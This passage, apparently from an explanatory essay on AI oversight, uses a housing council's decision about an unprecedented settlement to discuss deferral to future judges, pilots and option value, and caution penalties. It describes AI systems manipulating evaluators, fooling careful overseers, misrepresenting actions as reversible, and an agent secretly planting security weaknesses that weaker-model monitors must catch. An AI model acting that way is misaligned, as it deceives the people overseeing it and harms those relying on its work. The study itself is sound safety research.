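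2. The AI predicts whom that version would choose from the people who might exist the day after.
3. This continues for many rounds, with each person choosing someone they trust to know more or judge better.
4. The AI chooses today's action by predicting how much the last person in the chain would like it.

Nobody in the chain has to judge the distant future until they have learned enough to do so. Christiano and his co-authors think an AI system would mostly need to keep people safe and their options open while they work out what they want, and don't expect it to predict the final verdict in any detail.

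The AI would still need some idea of what better-informed people would say. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to train a model on the judgements of evaluators given more and more time to investigate, in the hope that the model will learn to report the truth. The model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is more careful than any in its training but can still be fooled.

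Deferring to later judges also risks being circular. Today's evaluators rely on them because they will know more, but the AI's actions help determine what they will believe and want. It may be much easier for a system to make people satisfied than to give them a good outcome. If residents of the settlement were the judges, a system could win their approval by persuading them that nobody needs a permanent home.

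In reply, the report proposes that people from one possible future judge another. People who would exist if the council built ordinary flats would evaluate the settlement, using the AI's honest answers about what would happen there. The system then gains nothing by making the settlement's residents easy to please, because their satisfaction doesn't decide the score. The report acknowledges that these judges may not share the preferences of anyone in the future they are judging.

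This is a good answer to manipulation, but it removes much of the reason for deferring. People living in the flats would lack experience of the settlement, just as the council does. Someone from a third possible future, with a similar settlement, might judge better. But the AI would still be predicting that person's verdict, and until someone lives in such a place, the prediction rests on the same limited evidence.

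The report also covers manipulation too subtle for anyone to notice. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Neither the person nor any observer can find anything wrong with how they reached this decision. But the person could have seen many other advertisements that seemed just as harmless, and almost all the resulting versions of them would think the paperclip plan a bad idea. An AI system could therefore give little weight to a conclusion that hardly any of these versions would reach.

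This rule could discard the right answer about a new way of life. Suppose 50 schedules for regrouping residents look equally good to the council, but people come to hate the settlement under 49 of them and love it under one. The system might treat the one favourable verdict as a sign of manipulation, even if that schedule works better. The report describes a similar problem with air. If people could think clearly only in ordinary air, and most other mixtures of gases slowly drove them mad, the rule would treat sanity as the exception. The report suggests correcting for this by favouring conditions close to those that people are adapted to. This would give the right answer about air, but it would also favour ordinary flats over any kind of settlement that people had never tried.

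## Trials and reversible steps before full approval

The council could let a few people live in a small version of the settlement instead of predicting what residents would say about it. If thirty volunteers moved in for two years, the outcome would no longer be unprecedented, because the other tenants could ask them what it was like. The volunteers would become surrogates, whose reports can predict other people's reactions better than a description does. They might also run into problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

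A trial is only useful if the council can still say no afterwards. Economists have worked out how much keeping that choice open is worth.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose that rejecting the settlement is worth 0. If the council approves it, there is a 70% chance of a good outcome worth 10 and a 30% chance of a bad one worth −20. Approving it outright is worth:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

This is slightly better than rejecting it. Now suppose the council can first run a pilot that costs 1 and has a probability d of revealing a bad outcome. If the pilot reveals a problem, the council rejects the plan, and otherwise it goes ahead. Running the pilot first is worth:

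0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × (1 − d) × 20 − 1 = 6d

| Chance that the pilot reveals a bad outcome | Value of running the pilot first | Value of approving outright |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The pilot is therefore worth running only if d is more than one sixth, assuming it never makes a good settlement look bad. If it does so with probability f, its value falls to 6d − 7f, which must still be above 1 to justify running it. A pilot that catches half of the bad outcomes but gives a false alarm for 30% of the good ones is worth 0.9, so the council would do slightly better to skip it.

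Planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk, because they ignore what they could learn before committing. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about whether to develop wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

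The value they leave out is called option value, or quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it as the difference between two averages:

(expected value if people choose after learning) − (value of the best choice without learning)

In the example, a council that knew the outcome in advance would approve only a good settlement, which gives an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. Without that knowledge, its best choice is worth 1. The option value is the difference, 6, so the council should pay up to 6 for a perfect pilot. Fisher shows that this option value equals the value to a firm of being able to postpone an investment. Waiting is valuable only if the firm learns something in the meantime and can still act on it.

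An irreversible step can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that immediate development can be the right choice if its benefits are large enough. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for holding back applies more widely than economists had thought, but can fail when people are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

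Pilots are also less useful when the full plan is easy to undo. If the council could close a bad settlement early and lose only 2 instead of 20, approving outright would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4, more than the 6 it would get from running even a perfect pilot first.

### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive while the land stayed undeveloped. Biologists, for example, can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without cutting the forest down. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with "dependent learning", where people can learn about an activity only by doing some of it. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to learn whether there is enough oil offshore to sell. Uncertainty then strengthens the argument for some development.

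The council can study the settlement's food bill without building anything. But it could wait ten years and still not know how it feels to change households every few months, so a pilot is better than a delay for that question.

The size of the pilot should depend on how much the council would learn from each additional resident. If it would learn nearly as much from thirty residents as from three hundred, it has little reason to start with more than thirty.

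### Voting after trying a policy

In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues had people vote on an AI-designed policy after trying it. The policy was a rule for sharing money in an online game. In each round, one player in a group of four received 10 coins, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Players chose how many coins to put into a shared fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60% before the rule divided it among them.

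Each group played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, with the order varied between groups. The players then voted on which rule to use in a final set of rounds for more money. If three of the four players chose a rule, it had a 75% chance of being used, so nobody could gain by voting tactically.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets an equal share | 66.2% |
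| Payouts depend on the number of coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Payouts depend on the fraction of their own coins that players contributed | 54.5% |
| People trained as referees decide the payouts | 63.3% |

The AI's rule was similar to the third rival, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their coins. In the most unequal groups, it got 47.4% of the vote, no better than that rival.

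Another comparison shows why it matters that real people tried the rules. Koster and colleagues had trained the AI on simulated players that imitated people's behaviour in earlier games. They trained a second AI on simulated players that tried to maximise their earnings. In unequal groups, the second AI's rule paid mostly the poorer players, who were the majority. But when real people played under it, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone. The first AI's rule was preferred by 57.2% of players.

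These votes are better evidence than approval of a written description would have been, because players had experienced both rules. But the session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid at most £8, so nobody had to plan their life around the result. Koster and colleagues also warn that majority voting can favour the many at the expense of the few, and at least a third of the votes went to the other rule in every comparison in the table. A tenant outvoted after a pilot of the settlement could lose a home, rather than the few coins a losing player gave up.

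### Trials of an AI-found drug

Medicine has a much more developed system of trials. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had given the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that was found with AI. The company calls it the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

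Drug companies test drugs in stages. As Carpenter and Ezell describe the system, Phase I trials check for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell the drug. Because some patients have already taken the drug and reported how they felt, nobody has to judge this from the molecule's structure.

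This works partly because researchers can compare many similar patients. A single settlement provides much less information than its number of residents suggests, since they share the same meals, quarrels and managers. If n residents' outcomes have a correlation of ρ with one another, they tell researchers about as much as this number of unconnected people:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the outcomes of thirty residents in one settlement have a correlation of 0.3, they provide about as much information as the outcomes of three independent people. Several small settlements in different towns would therefore be more informative than one with the same total number of residents.

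Regulators can also require companies to keep studying a drug after approval, but the studies often don't get done. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the US regulator approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies. Carpenter reports that more than seven in ten such commitments for drugs approved between 2013 and 2016 were late by the end of 2020. A council that approves a settlement on condition that someone studies it should therefore make the permission expire if the study doesn't happen.

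### Simulated previews

When even a small version would be expensive, people may be able to try a simulation instead. In *Premarket Forecasting of Really New Products*, Urban, Weinberg and Hauser (1994) describe a method called information acceleration, which they used for a carmaker considering whether to spend several hundred million dollars on a two-seat electric car.

In 1991, researchers interviewed 587 possible buyers in Los Angeles, 284 of whom previewed the electric car. A computer showed them an imagined 1995, including television advertisements and videos of other consumers talking about the car. They chose which sources to look at and for how long. The carmaker had also converted an existing car to electric power so that they could experience driving one.

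Other participants previewed petrol cars that were already on sale. Urban and colleagues could then estimate how much the preview distorted people's answers by comparing the forecast for one of these cars, the Toyota Celica, with its actual sales. For a second car, a fuel-efficient one, they set half the previews in the imagined future and half in 1991, partly to see whether talk about the environment made people overstate their interest.

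*Information acceleration to improve strategic management decisions* describes a later studio built to show 121 customers a future electric car. It argues that ordinary surveys are almost useless for really new products because people have nothing familiar to compare them with.

A preview can give people real experience of some features, such as how quietly an electric car runs. But they only saw or heard descriptions of the rest, such as depending on charging stations. The comparison with the Celica can't show how wrong people are about features they have never lived with. Similarly, tenants who spent a weekend in a mock-up of the settlement would learn whether the kitchens were too noisy, but not how it feels to leave a household for the tenth time.

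### What a trial can miss

Some effects appear only at full scale. Suppose the pilot has thirty residents in groups of ten, and the AI system regroups them at random every three months. After four groupings, each resident will have lived with about 77% of the others. In the full settlement of three hundred, with groups of the same size, the figure is about 12%. People in the full settlement would therefore mostly live with strangers, and the pilot would not show them what that is like. Pilot residents can also move back to an ordinary flat nearby, which might be impossible if the whole town adopted the plan.

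Other effects take decades to appear, so a two-year pilot can't show whether children who grow up without a permanent household find it hard to form lasting relationships as adults. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they want to know whether a treatment extends life, and they increasingly rely on measures they can observe sooner, such as tumour growth. Carpenter notes continuing debate about whether drugs approved this way bring the promised benefits. The council could measure children's friendships after two years, but nobody knows how well those predict adult life in such a place.

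Both limits reduce d in the earlier example. If only 40% of bad outcomes would show up in a small, short pilot, and the pilot catches 90% of those, d is 0.36. The pilot is then worth 2.16, still more than approving outright. But a successful pilot lowers the chance of a bad outcome only from 30% to about 22%, so the council should not treat it as proof that the settlement is safe.

A trial can also cause the harm it is meant to detect. Someone who releases a moth on a small plot to test whether it becomes a pest may be unable to get it back, and a child in the pilot can't have those two years again. Let h be the chance that a trial of a bad plan causes the full loss. The value of running the trial first falls from 6d to 6d × (1 − h). With perfect detection and an h of one half, it is 3. Carpenter similarly points out that when AI is regulated by trial and error, the most severe harms may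 create conditions that are hard to escape.

Volunteers may also differ from other tenants. Suppose 80% of the people who would volunteer would enjoy the settlement, but only 40% of other tenants would. If volunteers make up a tenth of the tenants, 44% of all tenants would enjoy it, but the pilot would show 80%. The council could hold a lottery among the volunteers and follow the losers too, which would fairly compare the settlement with ordinary flats for people who want to move. It wouldn't show how the other tenants would react. To learn that, the council could pay some reluctant tenants to try the place for a few months, provided they could leave.

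Finally, the pilot may change its participants' values, as the full settlement might. If researchers record those values before the participants move in, the other tenants can at least see how much of any disagreement comes from that change.

Making a trial easier to leave can change what it tests. If residents keep their old flats for two years, they can leave safely, but they may put less effort into getting on with a difficult household. The council would then learn how people live in the settlement when they have somewhere else to go.

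### Staying close to a safe default

When nobody can run a useful trial, another option is to make unfamiliar actions harder to choose. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this with a method called Calibrated Collective Oversight. Designers pick a cautious baseline action, such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which can be people or weaker AI systems, score the baseline and each action the main AI system proposes. The penalty for an action a is:

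Δ(a) = sum over overseers of |score for a − score for the baseline|

The system then takes the action with the highest value of U(a) − λ × Δ(a), where U(a) is the main system's rating of the action and λ sets the level of caution.

An AI system that runs the settlement could apply this penalty each time it considers regrouping a household, with leaving the household alone as the baseline. Suppose it rates regrouping at 6 and the baseline at 2, and the overseers' scores for the two options differ by 5 in total. If λ is 0.5, regrouping scores 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5, which is above 2, so the system goes ahead. If λ is 0.8 or higher, regrouping scores no more than 2, so the system leaves the household alone.

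The method adjusts λ after each decision:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the action caused harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η is the size of the adjustment. If α is 5% and η is 0.1, λ rises by 0.095 after a harmful action and falls by 0.005 after a harmless one. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one harmful one, which holds the long-run rate of harm to about one in twenty.

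Overman and Bayati prove that after T decisions the average loss is at most:

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

Here λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is the level at which the system always chooses the baseline. If λ₀ is 0 and λ* is 0.8, there can be at most 14 harmful decisions in the first hundred and 59 in the first thousand. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires a harmless baseline, a way to observe every loss, and overseers who score every other action at least slightly differently from the baseline. Overman and Bayati show that a fixed maximum delay in observing losses weakens the limit only temporarily.

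The test of the method used 300 programming tasks. An AI agent wrote three solutions to each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security weakness in the most thorough one. The least thorough solution was the baseline. Ten calls to a weaker model served as overseers, and each call was given the proposed solution and four random files from the project.

| Rule | Chose a solution with a planted weakness | Chose a solution that passed the tests |
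|---|---|---|
| Always use the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Accept 5% harm | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Accept 10% harm | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Accept 20% harm | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always use the most thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept harm close to each target, but with a 5% target the agent solved only about half as many tasks as it did without restrictions. The loss of useful solutions was probably smaller, because a solution could pass the tests and still contain a planted weakness. In a text-based adventure game, by contrast, the system with a 15% target earned about the same reward as it did without restrictions, and committed ethical violations 12.7% of the time instead of 21.5%.

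This approach suits small decisions that an AI system makes many times. It is a poor fit for the council's one-time decision about whether to build the settlement, because it becomes cautious only after harm has happened. Overman and Bayati also say that it is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes. The baseline may itself be harmful, since some tenants may be lonely in ordinary flats.

The penalty also applies equally to improvements and deteriorations. If an overseer gives the baseline a 5, an action that scores 9 gets the same penalty as one that scores 1. This makes sense if designers don't trust the overseers to tell good changes from bad, but it also holds back the best new ideas.

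### Matching approval to reversibility

Some developers and governments instead vary how much human approval an action needs. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks organisations to set points at which a person must approve an AI agent's actions, including before high-stakes or irreversible ones. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It required users to actively supervise it on sensitive sites such as email, and it refused some high-risk tasks.

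The earlier example shows why the standard for approval should depend on reversibility. If a good outcome has a value of 10 and a bad one has a value of −L, approving is better than rejecting only when the probability of a good outcome is more than L / (10 + L).

| Loss if the outcome is bad | Probability of a good outcome needed to approve |
|---|---|
| 2, because people can quickly undo it | 17% |
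| 20 | 67% |
| 200, because nobody can undo it | 95% |

An evaluator who is 70% confident could approve the first two but not the third. Reviewing fewer actions also helps people pay attention to the ones that matter. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity have warned that people who see too many requests for confirmation start approving them without checking.

Many designers also propose relaxing these checks as an agent proves reliable. That is reasonable for actions of the same kind, but a good record of booking repairs for the settlement is little evidence that the agent should be allowed to close a tenant's old flat.

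Someone also has to judge whether an action can be undone. The council could promise to close a failed settlement, but by then other people might be living in the tenants' old neighbourhood. An AI system seeking approval may describe a step as reversible when only the paperwork can be undone. The council should ask how long it would take to return people to something like their old lives, who would pay, and what they would lose in the meantime.

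### What caution costs

All these rules stop some good proposals, just as MONA excludes good strategies that nobody understands. With the odds and values in the original example, a council that rejected 100 plans it couldn't try first would on average lose 70 good ones, and the total value of the outcomes would be 100 lower than if it had approved them all.

Delay can also do harm, even when a trial succeeds. If rentosertib works, patients outside the trial will have gone three or four years without it. If each year of delay reduces the value of a good settlement by 5%, a perfect three-year pilot is worth about 5 instead of 6, and a perfect ten-year one about 3.2. Both are still better than approving outright, but a long trial of a low-risk plan could easily do more harm through delay than it prevents.

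Before rejecting a plan it can't test, the council could look for a version that is easier to undo. For instance, the settlement might start by regrouping people once a year and let anyone return to their previous household within a month.
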